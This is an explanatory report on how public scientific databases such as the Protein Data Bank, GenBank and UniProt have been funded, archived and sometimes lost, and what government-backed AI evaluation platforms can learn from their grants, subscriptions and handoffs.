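# Lessons from public scientific databases for government-backed AI evaluation

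## Public scientific databases and government tests of AI

A public scientific database is an organised store of research data that anyone may search and copy, usually free of charge. Molecular biologists keep protein structures in one and DNA sequences in another. Geographers use an archive of satellite images, and security engineers look up known software flaws in a government catalogue. Taxpayers cover most of the cost of the large ones. Some have run since the early 1970s, while others lost their funding, moved between agencies or closed.

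More recently, governments have begun to test artificial intelligence (AI) models, the trained programs behind chatbots and similar tools. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of governments that dates from November 2024, lists nine countries and the European Union as members in *Best Practice* (2026), its guide for people who test models. Their testing bodies are young, but they are starting to accumulate the same things as scientific databases, including data from outside contributors and records that someone will want to consult in ten years. Scientific databases faced the resulting problems decades earlier, and their history shows which arrangements lasted.

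### From deposit to download

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) was the first open digital archive in biology. It holds the three-dimensional structures of proteins and nucleic acids, meaning the position of each atom in the molecule. It opened in 1971 at Brookhaven National Laboratory with seven structures, according to *Protein Data Bank*, a short history by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Staff mailed copies to anyone who asked, on magnetic tape or on punch cards that each held the data for one atom. The archive now holds more than 230,000 structures.

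In *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, Berman and Burley divide the work of running such an archive into six steps: taking data in, validating it, curating it, storing it, making it searchable and distributing it.

Researchers formally submit the data they produce, a process called deposition. In 2023, structural biologists from every inhabited continent deposited 17,063 new structures with the PDB. Depositors also supply metadata, a structured description of how they produced the data. Each entry receives an accession identifier, a permanent code used to cite it in papers and other databases. For instance, 1aoi is the code for the nucleosome core particle, the spool around which cells wind their DNA.

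Validation means checking an entry, both automatically and by experts, against known constraints and the underlying measurements. For many years the PDB mostly checked geometry and chemistry, such as whether the atoms sat at plausible angles. A structure can pass these checks and still fit the experimental data badly. In 2008 the PDB began requiring depositors to submit their X-ray measurements too, which let its software compare every new X-ray structure with those measurements. The software writes a report on each entry, which goes to the depositor, then to journal editors and reviewers, and finally to anyone who uses the structure.

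In curation, staff check, standardise and annotate entries. PDB curators look for inconsistencies within an entry, compare the protein's sequence with sequence databases, and make atom names match a common vocabulary. They also add information the depositor may have left out, such as which mutations cause disease.

The last three steps have each needed repeated rebuilding. The file format that the PDB introduced in 1976 followed the 80 columns of a punch card, which capped the number of atoms an entry could hold. A newer format without that limit became the master version in 2014. This format arranges all the information in tables, from which programmers can build a searchable database. Distribution moved from tape to compact disc to the internet, and users downloaded more than 3.1 billion structure files in 2023. The whole archive took up about 1.4 terabytes that year, small enough to fit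 on a single desktop drive. Berman and Burley estimated that determining all those structures again would cost about $21 billion.

### Archives and curated databases

The PDB is an archival database, which means it stores data as the producers submitted it, checked but not rewritten. So is GenBank, the DNA sequence collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH's National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) runs GenBank, and its *GenBank Overview* describes direct submissions from researchers as GenBank's most important source of new data. Machines and staff process each submission before release, and GenBank exchanges data every day with partner archives in Europe and Japan. *GenBank 2025 update*, by Sayers, Cavanaugh and colleagues, reports 34 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA, in over 4.7 billion sequences.

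In a curated database, staff select, correct and interpret data from other sources. The best-known example is Swiss-Prot, a collection of protein sequences with expert notes on what each protein does. NCBI compares archival databases to research articles and curated databases to a review article on the same subject. Only the original authors may alter an archival record, whereas a curated record is a synthesis by named editors, and other editors might have reached a different one.

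The choice affects users, as a recent reorganisation of Swiss-Prot's parent database shows. Swiss-Prot merged in 2003 with a much larger, computer-annotated collection to form the UniProt Knowledgebase. By June 2025 the expert-reviewed part had 573,661 entries, according to *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites*. The computer-annotated part had hundreds of millions, many of them near-duplicates, and UniProt has been cutting it back. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, found that about 126 million entries had left the main database during 2025 and that UniProt had marked almost 59 million more for removal. Every Swiss-Prot entry stayed. Searches should become quicker and cleaner, but only 22.6% of the entries for archaea, single-celled organisms that include many species nobody has grown in a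 laboratory, were due to remain.

None of those sequences is lost, because UniProt keeps them in an archive called UniParc. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder object only that researchers will no longer come across them in an ordinary search. An organisation that keeps an archive underneath its curated collection can be selective, since a later editor can reverse the selection. A body that tests AI models makes a similar choice between keeping every raw result and publishing only its own summary.

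### Six cases

A database's funder and its host, which runs it from day to day, are often different organisations, and a database can lose either one. A handoff is a database's move to a new host. GenBank went through one in 1992, when it moved to NCBI, which Congress had created only four years earlier (NCBI, 2013).

| Database | Contents | Began | Main funders | Host | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
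| Protein Data Bank | Structures of proteins and nucleic acids | 1971 | NSF, NIH and the US Department of Energy for the US centre; European and Asian funders for its partners | Brookhaven National Laboratory at first; now an international consortium of data centres | Open and free |
| GenBank | DNA and RNA sequences | 1982 | NIH | NCBI since 1992 | Open and free |
| Swiss-Prot/UniProt | Protein sequences with expert annotation | 1986 | NIH, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and the Swiss government | A consortium of European and US institutes | Open and free; unreviewed entries cut back |
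| Genome Database | Maps of human genes | 1990 | A private foundation at first, then mainly US agencies | Johns Hopkins University, then later hosts | Closed |
| Landsat | Satellite images of the Earth's land surface | 1972 | US government | US Geological Survey, with NASA building the satellites | Open; images free since 2008 |
| National Vulnerability Database | Known security flaws in software | 2005 | US government | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Open; fell behind on new entries in 2024 |

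Landsat and the National Vulnerability Database are outside biology, and they get their data differently from the other four. Landsat's images come from the government's own satellites, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone to deposit data. The National Vulnerability Database adds analysis to the flaw reports other people file, so its workload grows with the number of flaws they find.

### What an AI evaluation consists of

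An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and scores its outputs. Testers use different terms. The International Network calls the set of tasks itself an "evaluation" and each question in it a "test item". Many researchers call a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise, which is less confusing.

*Inspect*, free software from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, divides a test into three components. A dataset holds the questions, each with a target answer. A solver sends each question to the model and collects the reply, and a scorer compares the reply with the target. In one sample question, boots are in a bathtub, Jackson leaves the hall, and Chloe then moves the boots to the pantry. The model must identify where the boots were at the beginning, and the target is "bathtub". Since a model may answer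 in a whole paragraph, a second model can do the scoring. The result is typically the share of questions the model answered correctly, with a margin of error.

That share can change even when the model stays the same, depending on the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts the tester allows, or the amount of computation the model may use on each answer. Two companies can also offer the same model under the same name with materially different abilities, for example because one of them has compressed it to save money. The International Network therefore asks testers to keep full logs of every run, together with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. Without this metadata, a score may be right, but nobody else can check it, just as nobody can check a protein structure without its X-ray measurements.

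### What a government platform does

An evaluation platform consists of the people, computers, test data and records used to test AI models and keep the results. A government-backed platform may do one or more of three jobs: hold test data, run the tests, and keep and publish the results.

NIST, the US measurement agency, started a platform in July 2026 that combines all three. In its road map for the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), NIST (2026) invites outside organisations to submit datasets that nobody else can see, each with a task. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data in order of arrival. It publishes a leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores with their uncertainty. The agency describes its role as a "neutral 3rd party".

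NIST's *AITE Overview* sets out the opening tests, all of which give the model an image with some text and ask for text back:

| Test | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error: the average squared gap between the model's number and the correct one |
| Curation of variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
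| Recognition of public-safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost: a weighted combination of missed events and false alarms |

The platform is still very small. At launch it had results from one model, and NIST says its growth will depend on capacity and how many outsiders take part. The PDB was also small in 1971, with seven structures.

Other bodies do only some of the jobs, or share them with others. The British institute gives Inspect away so that anyone can run tests on their own computers. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), NIST's centre for testing advanced AI, works with outside test developers. One of them, Scale AI, published a benchmark in October 2026 for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. A body can also stop doing one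 of the jobs unintentionally. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November, reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. If a testing body keeps working but stops publishing, outsiders cannot judge the quality of its work.

### Why the comparison is worth making

A protein archive such as the Protein Data Bank (PDB) and an AI testing platform are both shared resources that depend on contributions from many parties and yield benefits that no single user has much reason to pay for. In 2023 the PDB's US centre budgeted about $2.5 million of federal money for distributing data, and its research website received visits from about 8.2 million internet addresses, or roughly 30 cents per address. Berman and Burley estimate that structural biologists, who deposit the data, probably make up less than 1% of the users. Almost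 all users therefore benefit from work done by people they don't know, and each would do better to wait for somebody else to pay.

Much of the same argument applies to a careful test of an AI model. A hospital, a school district and an insurer could all use the result, but few such organizations could afford to build the test. Once the result is public, sharing it with another reader costs almost nothing. The argument is weaker when one customer wants an answer for its own use, such as a ministry asking about a particular threat, because that customer can pay for the test.

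There is also good reason to doubt that these lessons carry over, because AI companies have a stake in the results of tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), a proposal for an independent body to accredit and fund testers, states that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests that companies produce or on assessors they select. That is an overstatement, since the US and British institutes run their own tests, but CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary. Biologists also have a stake in their results, since a poor validation report can embarrass a laboratory in front of a journal editor. But the PDB does not rank laboratories, while AI leaderboards rank companies that compete for the same customers.

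Publication also reduces the value of an AI test, whereas a protein structure gains value as people use it. More than 90% of new X-ray structures now rely on earlier structures or on computed models. Developers train AI models on enormous quantities of public text. If test items or close copies of them end up in that text, which researchers call contamination, a model's score rises without any gain in ability. AITE's answer is sequestered test data, meaning items that the tester holds and never shows to those who build the models. Databases offer only a partial precedent. GenBank will withhold a new sequence at the author's request, but only until the author's paper appears, whereas a hidden test has to stay hidden for as long as anyone relies on it.

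AI models go out of date much faster than the structures in the archive. The nucleosome structure with the code 1aoi dates from 1997 and was still the archive's most cited structure as of January 2023. According to NIST, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and its next version, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, so a test of GLM-5.2 described the company's newest model for 59 days. That result still belongs in the record, because measuring progress requires a series of dated results and some people will keep using GLM-5.2, but a buyer choosing between new models that September needed a different test.

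## How government grants have kept databases running

Keeping old results available costs money every year, and the PDB has no permanent source of that money in the United States. Its US centre depends on federal awards that now last about five years, after which its staff have to persuade the government to fund it again.

### From one funder to eight

NSF first supported the PDB indirectly. In 1973 the agency funded CRYSNET, a computing network for crystallographers, which covered some of the PDB's costs, according to Berman and Burley. Thomas Koetzle, who ran the archive at Brookhaven National Laboratory, then sent NSF an unsolicited proposal, and the agency made its first direct award in November 1975. The archive took in 18 structures that year, bringing its total to 37.

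NSF was the only agency funding the archive directly until 1989, when the Department of Energy and parts of the NIH joined it. In 1994 NSF, the Department of Energy and two arms of the NIH (the National Library of Medicine and the National Institute of General Medical Sciences) signed a memorandum of understanding to support the archive together. Two years later the four made a joint four-year award to Brookhaven (NSF, 1996). A second memorandum in 2003 added four more NIH institutes and centres, bringing the total to eight funders.

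The agencies chose the host by open competition. Brookhaven won in 1995 and lost the next competition, in 1998, to the Research Collaboratory for Structural Bioinformatics (RCSB), a group led from Rutgers University that still runs the US centre. Rutgers University's *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* gives the figures for the last two awards below.

| Five-year award | Total | Average per year |
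|---|---|---|
| From 1998 | about $10 million | $2 million |
| From 2004 | about $30 million | $6 million |
| 2019–2023 | $34.3 million | $6.9 million |
| Through 2028 | $49.4 million | $9.9 million |

The increases are smaller after inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 35% between 2004 and 2019, so the third award was worth less per year than the second, although the archive had more than quadrupled in size. The latest award roughly restores the purchasing power of 2004. The centre probably coped because partners in Europe and Asia took on much of the work, and because the centre and its partners all moved to the same software for receiving and checking structures.

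### Why several funders are safer than one

Four of the eight agencies that signed in 2003 have since stopped paying. The US centre, RCSB PDB, lists the National Library of Medicine and three other parts of the NIH among its past funders. One new NIH institute has joined. If any of the four agencies that left had been the only funder, its departure could have closed the archive. With eight funders, the others could make up the difference, and the total award went up.

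A weakness of this arrangement is that all the US funders answer to the same president and depend on the same Congress. The PDB's centres abroad protect it better because they have separate funders. The European centre gets its money from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), the Wellcome Trust, British research councils and the European Union, and Japanese agencies pay for the centre in Japan. The centres outside the United States processed about 60% of the structures submitted in 2023, and users can also download the data from Europe or Japan. If the US centre lost its money, the remaining centres would have much more work, but they would already have the data and trained staff.

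The legal form of an award might also matter. Under a cooperative agreement, US agency staff take a substantial part in the work the agency funds, whereas under an ordinary research grant they mostly leave it to the recipient. Officials who help to run a database will probably understand what would stop working if the funding ended. Research grants also suit databases poorly because reviewers look for new discoveries, and a database that has worked well for 30 years may have few to offer.

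There is little evidence, though, that a cooperative agreement makes a host safer. The NIH pays its share of the PDB through an R01, its standard research project grant. FlyBase, a database of fruit-fly genes, had a U24, a type of cooperative agreement, according to the grant record in NIH's *FlyBase*. The NIH cancelled that award in 2025, a year after renewing it. The number and independence of the funders seem to matter more than the form of the contract.

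A platform for testing AI models could spread its costs in a similar way. A health ministry has reason to pay for tests of medical ability and a defence ministry for tests of hacking ability, and both could use the same computers, staff and archive. Decisions would be slower, though, because each funder would want its own tests done first. Adding a second country as a funder would make the platform's funding more secure than adding a second ministry.

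### GenBank's place in law

GenBank doesn't have to win a competition every five years, because it is part of a government centre. In the mid-1980s, planners at the National Library of Medicine proposed a centre for molecular biology data. *Don Lindberg and the Creation of the National Center for Biotechnology Information*, by Masys and Benson, two of the centre's founders, describes a meeting in October 1986 at which they suggested that the library might take over GenBank. The director of the NIH institute then sponsoring it replied, "Of course, you don't want librarians taking care of gene sequences."

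Representative Claude Pepper introduced bills to create the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) in 1986 and 1987. Congress included his proposal in a larger health law, which President Reagan signed on 4 November 1988. The law directed NCBI to build and manage systems for storing and sharing knowledge of molecular biology, research better computing methods, help researchers and doctors use them, and coordinate international data collection.

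A law of this kind makes it hard for an agency head to abolish the centre or change its purpose, since only Congress can amend the law. But it doesn't provide money. The library's planners had asked for an extra $9.7 million a year and 34 more staff, and Congress had to approve that spending separately. Congress still decides each year how much to appropriate. NCBI grew from fewer than a dozen people to more than 700 under this system, but the law didn't guarantee that growth.

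The four tasks also do not mention GenBank by name, so managers could in principle shrink it in favour of another database and still comply with the law. Legislators who want a government AI testing centre to keep a public archive of results should therefore write both the centre and the archive into the law. Otherwise an administration could keep the centre open and let the archive lapse.

### What archiving costs

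Berman and Burley worked out the PDB's unit costs from the US centre's 2023 budget. The centre spent about $2.8 million on receiving, checking and annotating 6,698 new structures, or roughly $420 each. Preserving the whole archive of 214,070 structures cost another $2.2 million, or about $10 per structure per year. They compare these costs with an assumed cost of about $100,000 to determine an average structure in the laboratory.

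These numbers are the source of the often-repeated estimate that archiving data costs about 1% as much as producing it. The initial $420 is 0.4% of $100,000. Adding preservation and the $2.5 million spent on distribution brings the centre's total cost to $7.5 million, or 1.1% of the $670 million that the year's 6,698 structures would have cost at $100,000 each.

The ratio for biology as a whole seems to be lower still. The Global Biodata Coalition's *GBC Letter of Understanding* (2026), which research funders support, estimates that the world spends at least $600 million a year on biological databases and probably more than $600 billion on the research they serve, a ratio of about 0.1%. Both numbers are rough minimums, so the true ratio could be quite different. Much of that research also produces little data that anyone would deposit.

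Estimates of the archive's value also rely on the $100,000 price. In 2017 the Rutgers Office of Research Analytics put the cost of replicating the PDB at $12 billion. RCSB PDB's *Economic Analysis* multiplies $100,000 by the number of structures to get more than $20 billion. The same calculation would give the 2017 figure for 120,000 structures, which is close to the size of the archive at the time. Rutgers University's *Protein Data Bank at Rutgers Awarded $34.5 Million Grant* gives $15 billion, and RCSB PDB's latest figure is $23 billion.

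These are estimates of cost and a poor guide to value. The total rises by $100,000 whenever someone deposits a structure, whether or not anybody uses it, and as of January 2023 nobody had cited the papers describing about a quarter of the structures. Redoing the old work would also be cheaper than doing it the first time, because laboratory methods have improved and some small proteins now take days or weeks instead of years. Above all, the archive exists in many copies, including some inside drug companies, so nobody would have to redetermine 230,000 structures if the US centre closed.

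In another respect, the estimate is too low, because it counts laboratory costs and leaves out uses of the data that nobody foresaw in 1971. For example, AlphaFold2, an AI program that predicts protein structures, was trained on the PDB, and its makers won part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

### The 1% ratio applied to an AI test

Suppose a government institute spends $2 million on a new test of whether AI models can break into computer networks. The money would pay for experts to write the tasks, people to attempt them for comparison, and computing time for the first few models. At 1%, the institute would set aside $20,000 to check, describe, store and share the results. That would pay for about seven weeks of a data specialist's work, if the specialist costs $150,000 a year including overheads. Keeping the files afterwards would cost $200 a year at the PDB's rate of 0.01%.

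The calculation holds only if test logs are as cheap to store, relative to their production cost, as protein structures are, testers already use a standard format, nobody has to guard secret test items, and the institute produces enough tests to keep its specialists busy. The last condition is the least likely to be met. The PDB's US centre spreads its costs over thousands of similar structures a year. An institute with ten such tests a year would spend $20 million on testing. A 1% share would provide $200,000, but a team of four specialists would cost $600,000, or 3%.

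Even 3% would be a modest price, because some AI results cannot be replaced. A biologist can grow a protein crystal again, but once a company withdraws a model it never released for download, no outsider can repeat its tests.

### Most databases don't survive

The PDB and GenBank are unusual in having lasted. Attwood and colleagues (2015) followed 326 biological databases over 18 years, during which more than 60% shut down. Another 14% remained only as archives that nobody updated, so at most about a quarter, or some 85 databases, were still running normally. Most of the surviving databases were important to their host institution's main work and had core support from it.

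A narrower set of numbers comes from the journal *Nucleic Acids Research*, which publishes an annual issue on databases. More than 1,700 made their debut there between 1991 and 2016, and in early 2017 there were 105 that had been available for over 15 years. By March 2018, 12 of the 105 had dead links, broken websites or notices telling people not to use them. Of the other 93, 67 had published an update at least five years after their first article, and 63 of those named their funders:

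| Funding of 63 long-lived databases | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government money only | 34 | 54% |
| A single funder of any kind | 24 | 38% |
| A single government funder | 20 | 32% |
| No government money | 4 | 6% |

(The categories overlap.) The NIH alone supported 29 of the databases.

Of these databases, 62% had more than one funder, but this doesn't show that databases should seek several, because the figures include only databases that survived. If 62% of those that closed also had several funders, then having several made no difference. Ruling out this survivorship bias would require data on the closed databases. The funding statements also give no amounts, so a database with one large funder and one tiny one counts as having two.

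Attwood and colleagues have better evidence because their initial list included databases that later failed. Even so, the link between institutional support and survival may exist because universities choose to pay for databases that are already successful, rather than because their money keeps databases alive.

The same caution applies to lessons for AI testing. The PDB, GenBank, UniProt, Landsat and the National Vulnerability Database are all still operating, which is partly why they are well documented. Of six databases picked at random from Attwood's list, probably only one or two would still be running normally. The case for having several funders therefore rests more on the PDB's history, in which the archive kept running after four agencies left, than on how many surviving databases have several funders.

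Imker (2025), in *Sustainability during instability*, interviewed people at nine long-standing databases that had received US federal money. Some reported sudden cuts, more competition for grants, and staff time diverted to fundraising. The sample again includes only databases that survived, and two of the nine asked to remain anonymous. Their accounts are still useful for describing what happens before a database closes, while it is online and outsiders may not notice a problem.

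### When a funder changes its mind

In 2007 the National Library of Medicine moved millions of dollars from grants for infrastructure to research on informatics. *Funding Cuts Threaten Big Data*, Akst's summary of a report in *Nature*, says that at least five widely used databases ended up short of money and close to shutting down. The library also housed GenBank. Congress had charged it with running its own centre, but it had no such duty towards databases at universities, and it could cut off their funding by changing what its grants were for.

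The National Human Genome Research Institute, another part of the NIH, told the teams running nine databases in 2016 to find new funding models by 2020. Some databases have since started charging fees or taking donations. The institute is also the main funder of FlyBase, whose curators collect information on fruit-fly genes, mutations and laboratory stocks from published papers.

FlyBase had been funded through a single grant to Harvard University since 1992, according to The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux*. In April 2024 the NIH renewed the grant through January 2029, with $2.13 million for the first year. In May 2025 the NIH cancelled all its grants to Harvard, including this one. FlyBase's teams at Indiana University and the University of Cambridge also lost their funding, which came through Harvard. According to FlyBase (2025),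 Harvard paid its eight FlyBase staff for a few months, then laid them all off.

The US teams raised about $150,000 in donations, enough to replace 26 days of the lost grant. Cambridge found money for one to two years from European fly researchers, the Wellcome Trust and the university. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government had acted unconstitutionally in cancelling Harvard's funding. By March 2026 the US teams had their grant back, but the NIH had ended the payments to Cambridge, according to FlyBase (2026). The Cambridge curators do most of the work of adding new findings. In July 2026 FlyBase was asking laboratories for $250 a year for each fly researcher, and warned that without that money the database would freeze in its current state.

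FlyBase lost its funding because the government cut off its host, Harvard, not because of any problem with its work. Having several US funders would not have helped if they had all stopped paying Harvard at once, and the same would be true of the PDB's US centre if the government ever had a similar dispute with Rutgers. Direct grants to Indiana and Cambridge would have helped, because two teams could then have kept working after the third lost its money. FlyBase plans to move into the Alliance of Genome Resources, a combined database for several laboratory species. That should cut costs, but the same NIH institute pays for the Alliance, so FlyBase will still depend on one funder.

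If updates stopped, FlyBase would still hold decades of sound information on genes, but an AI testing platform would soon be out of date. The platform therefore needs a host that can keep operating despite a dispute with its government, or a second organisation able to run the tests.

### The Global Biodata Coalition

Research funders have tried to deal with these problems together through the Global Biodata Coalition, whose ten listed members include the NIH, NSF, the Wellcome Trust and UK Research and Innovation. It has designated 52 databases as Global Core Biodata Resources, on which much other research depends. In the coalition's *Safeguarding Global Biodata Resources in a Challenging Funding Landscape* (2025), its executive director reported that 32 of the 52 received US federal money, and that this was the primary or a critical source of funding for 26. Managers of more than half the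 databases represented at a recent meeting said changes in US policy were already hurting them.

The coalition can coordinate funders but has no power over them. Its founding letter is informal and not legally binding. Members pay for its secretariat on a sliding scale, with the largest funders expected to pay at least $300,000 a year and the smallest at least $30,000. If all ten members paid $300,000, the total would be $3 million a year, or 0.5% of the $600 million that funders spend on databases. Even if the coalition had spent its whole budget on databases in 2025, it couldn't have rescued many of them.

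So far the coalition has produced mostly information: an inventory of databases, the list of 52, studies of how researchers use them, and a white paper with nine principles for funding them jointly. Guy Cochrane, its scientific head, argues that the underlying problem is short-term grants from too few funders, which leave managers unable to plan. Cochrane explained in *Why securing the sustainability of biodata resources has never been more important* that the coalition intended to start work in 2026 on pilot projects for other ways of funding databases.

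In March 2026 the Global Biodata Coalition announced a €5 million grant from the European Commission, part of a five-year arrangement that supports its secretariat until 2030. That October, the Commission funded databases directly, awarding €30 million to UniProt, €19 million to GENCODE, which annotates the human and mouse genomes, and €8 million to Europe PMC, a library of biomedical papers (Allueva y Álava, 2026, *European Commission grants €57 million to critical open data resources*). UniProt has long depended on the NIH, and its award adds a large funder outside the United States.

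EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute and its partners run all three databases. The institute also hosts the coalition's secretariat, and one of its staff is interim co-chair of the coalition's board alongside a Commission official. People who run databases know what they need, so there is a case for including them in the coalition's decisions. But funders that form a similar coalition for AI testing should be more careful about letting test providers help set priorities, because an AI company can make or lose a lot of money on a result. They could safely copy the coalition's first step, which was to list the shared resources and find out who pays for each.

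## Subscriptions, membership fees and company money

Some databases have replaced grants with payments from their users. They no longer depend on a government's next budget, but charging for access shuts out people who would have found the data useful.

### The price of a paywall

Suppose a database costs $1 million a year to run and 1,000 laboratories use it. Access is worth $3,000 a year to 400 of them and $500 a year to the other 600. If the database charges each laboratory $2,500 a year, the 400 pay and cover the whole cost, but the other 600 leave and lose access worth a total of $300,000 a year. Excluding them saves almost nothing, because another copy of the data costs so little.

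A $1 million grant would avoid this loss, since everyone could use the data for free, but the database would then need someone to renew the grant. The database could instead charge the first group $2,100 and the second $300, which would raise $1.02 million and keep all its users. But the groups are hard to tell apart, because every laboratory has a reason to say it can't afford much. Databases that charge therefore base their prices on things they can observe, such as whether the user is a company or how often a university visits the site.

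Gabella, Durinx and Appel (2018), in *Funding knowledgebases*, compared 12 ways of paying for a database and concluded that most conflict with open access or favour wealthier users. They would prefer research funders to set aside a fixed share of their grants. They estimated that 0.9% of the €21 billion that five large funders spend on the life sciences each year would pay for all the major biological databases. All three work at the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, which helps to run UniProt and would benefit from such a scheme. No funder had adopted the scheme when they wrote.

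Mixed funding is common in practice. OECD's *Business models for sustainable research data repositories*, a 2017 study by an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers 48 repositories, and about half drew on more than one source of income. The five resources below have all relied heavily on fees:

| Resource | Contents | Main payers | What others get for free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Prot, from 1998 to the early 2000s | Protein sequences with expert notes | Companies and the Swiss government | Everything, but only for academics |
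| The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR), since 2014 | Genes of thale cress, the standard laboratory plant | Universities, governments and companies | Data more than a year old and a few newer pages |
| Kyoto Encyclopedia of Genes and Genomes (KEGG), since 2011 | Maps of how genes and molecules interact | Companies, and academics who want bulk files | The website, but only for academics |
| Cambridge Structural Database | Crystal structures of small molecules | Universities and companies | One structure at a time |
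| Linguistic Data Consortium | Recorded speech and text for language technology | Member organisations | Usually nothing, though students can apply for free data |

### Company licences at Swiss-Prot

In 1996 Swiss-Prot nearly closed. Research grants had funded it since 1986, but it could no longer get them because it was more of a service than basic research, according to *Bioinformatics on a national scale*. A bid for European Union money had also failed, and the staff had two months to find a solution.

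Expasy's *SWISS-PROT funding crisis* (1996) is Amos Bairoch's account of the search for money to support the database group he led. The work in Geneva needed less than $500,000 a year. About a quarter of US visits to the group's website came from companies, so Bairoch hoped companies would contribute voluntarily. The first gift was $20,000, or about 4% of a year's costs. Scientists sent more than 2,500 messages of support, which raised little money but probably helped persuade politicians. The canton of Geneva paid for the rest of 1996, and interim funding kept the database going until the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics (SIB) opened in March 1998.

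The new institute expected the Swiss government to cover half of Swiss-Prot's costs. A company called GeneBio would raise the other half by selling licences to commercial users, from €2,500 a year for a start-up to €90,000 for the largest firms, while academics paid nothing. Gabella and colleagues report that the licences brought in much more than the government contributed. By 2004 the group had grown to 80 people, and the database had more than quadrupled in six years.

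The licences seem to have ended because the NIH made a better offer. In 2002 the National Human Genome Research Institute and five other parts of the NIH awarded $15 million over three years for the merger that created UniProt, which anyone could use free of charge and without restrictions. Gabella and colleagues give both 2002 and 2004 as the year when Swiss-Prot became free for companies again. Licences also make it harder for other databases to include the data, a problem that Bairoch had worried about in 1996 and that exempting academics from the fee does not solve.

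UniProt gave up its income from companies, which widened its use but made it dependent on grants. By 2017 it was spending about $17 million a year, of which 39% came from the Swiss government, 32% from the NIH and 25% from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. The NIH grant was due to end in April 2018, so almost a third of the budget was again up for renewal.

### TAIR and KEGG

TAIR's curators read papers on thale cress and record what each gene does. The NSF paid for almost all of this work from 1999. In 2009 it told the staff that it would cut their funding by 25% a year and stop in 2013. Four remaining staff members then set up a non-profit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and began charging for subscriptions in January 2014.

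Reiser, Berardini and colleagues, who worked at Phoenix, had considered other kinds of fee. Their 2016 paper, *Sustainable funding for biocuration*, explains that an earlier attempt at voluntary sponsorship by companies had rewarded free riders. Charging researchers to submit data would not have raised enough either, because TAIR's own curators entered most of the data.

TAIR based its prices for universities on use. It estimated each subscriber's share of all visits, multiplied this by the total revenue it needed, and gave larger subscribers a discount. For example, if TAIR needed $860,000, a university with 0.5% of the visits would pay $4,300 before any discount. Charging by use is fairer than charging by the size of the university, since some large universities have few plant biologists, but a library's bill can rise because its researchers find the database useful. Librarians complained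 about the uncertainty, and TAIR began offering prices fixed for several years.

Within a year, subscriptions were bringing in $860,000 annually, close to TAIR's budget when it began. Visits fell by only 2%, from 401,471 between 1 September and 7 November 2013, before TAIR charged, to 392,242 in the same weeks of 2015, and the number of pages viewed rose. Some people could still have lost access, because only about half of the internet addresses that visited TAIR in September 2015 belonged to subscribing institutions. People at the other addresses were limited to a few free pages a month unless they bought their own subscriptions.

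TAIR's coverage suffered more than its use. *Recent major changes to TAIR*, written by its staff, reports that they add new findings more slowly than they did at the peak of NSF funding. They had no grant to revise the description of the whole Arabidopsis genome and relied on more than 100 volunteers. They planned to finish by January 2024 but submitted the result in April 2025.

| TAIR subscribers | October 2015 | August 2025 |
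|---|---|---|
| Countries | 2 | 1 |
| Groups of institutions | 4 | 10 |
| Single institutions | 146 | 220 |
| Individuals | 240 | 517 |
| Companies | 10 | 5 |

Subscriptions have made TAIR less dependent on any one government, but most of its money still comes from public research. Universities and other academic institutions supply 61% of the revenue and national subscriptions another 25%, according to *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024*. A general cut in research budgets would hurt TAIR too, though probably more slowly than the end of a grant would. BioCyc (2016), a collection of databases on genomes and metabolism, also switched to subscriptions, hoping they would bring in more money than government grants and do so more reliably.

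KEGG charges for a different part of its service, bulk downloads of its files. Minoru Kanehisa, who started it in Japan in 1995, had kept it going with a series of short grants. In 2011 its main funder was reorganised into an agency that paid for combining databases but not for individual ones. Kanehisa was also approaching retirement, which made new grants harder to win. That July, KEGG began charging academics for bulk downloads but kept its website free for them. Companies already needed a licence.

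According to statements collected in *KEGG as a self-sustaining database* (Kanehisa, 2022), public money covered the whole cost of the database before 2011, a third in 2014, a tenth in 2017 and still about a tenth in 2022. Monthly visitors to the website rose from 150,000–200,000 in 2011 to 400,000–500,000 in 2014, so charging for bulk files clearly didn't drive away ordinary readers, who had no use for them. The charge fell on researchers who analyse the whole database by computer or want to build it into a service of their own, and visitor numbers can't show how many of them gave up.

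### The Cambridge Structural Database

Subscriptions have sustained the Cambridge Structural Database for much longer. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, a British charity that began work in 1965, collects the crystal structures of small molecules, including many drugs. The database held more than 1.3 million structures by the end of 2024. Subscriptions provided 91% of the centre's £9.9 million income that year, according to its *Trustees’ report and financial statements for the year ending 31st December 2024* (2024).

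The centre tries to set academic fees high enough to maintain the data, and uses company fees to develop the database and its software. Bruno and Groom (2014), who both worked at the centre, defend this split in *A crystallographic perspective on sharing data and knowledge*. They argue that if companies paid for the upkeep, a few bad years in the drug industry could endanger the archive. Academics also benefit from software that companies paid for.

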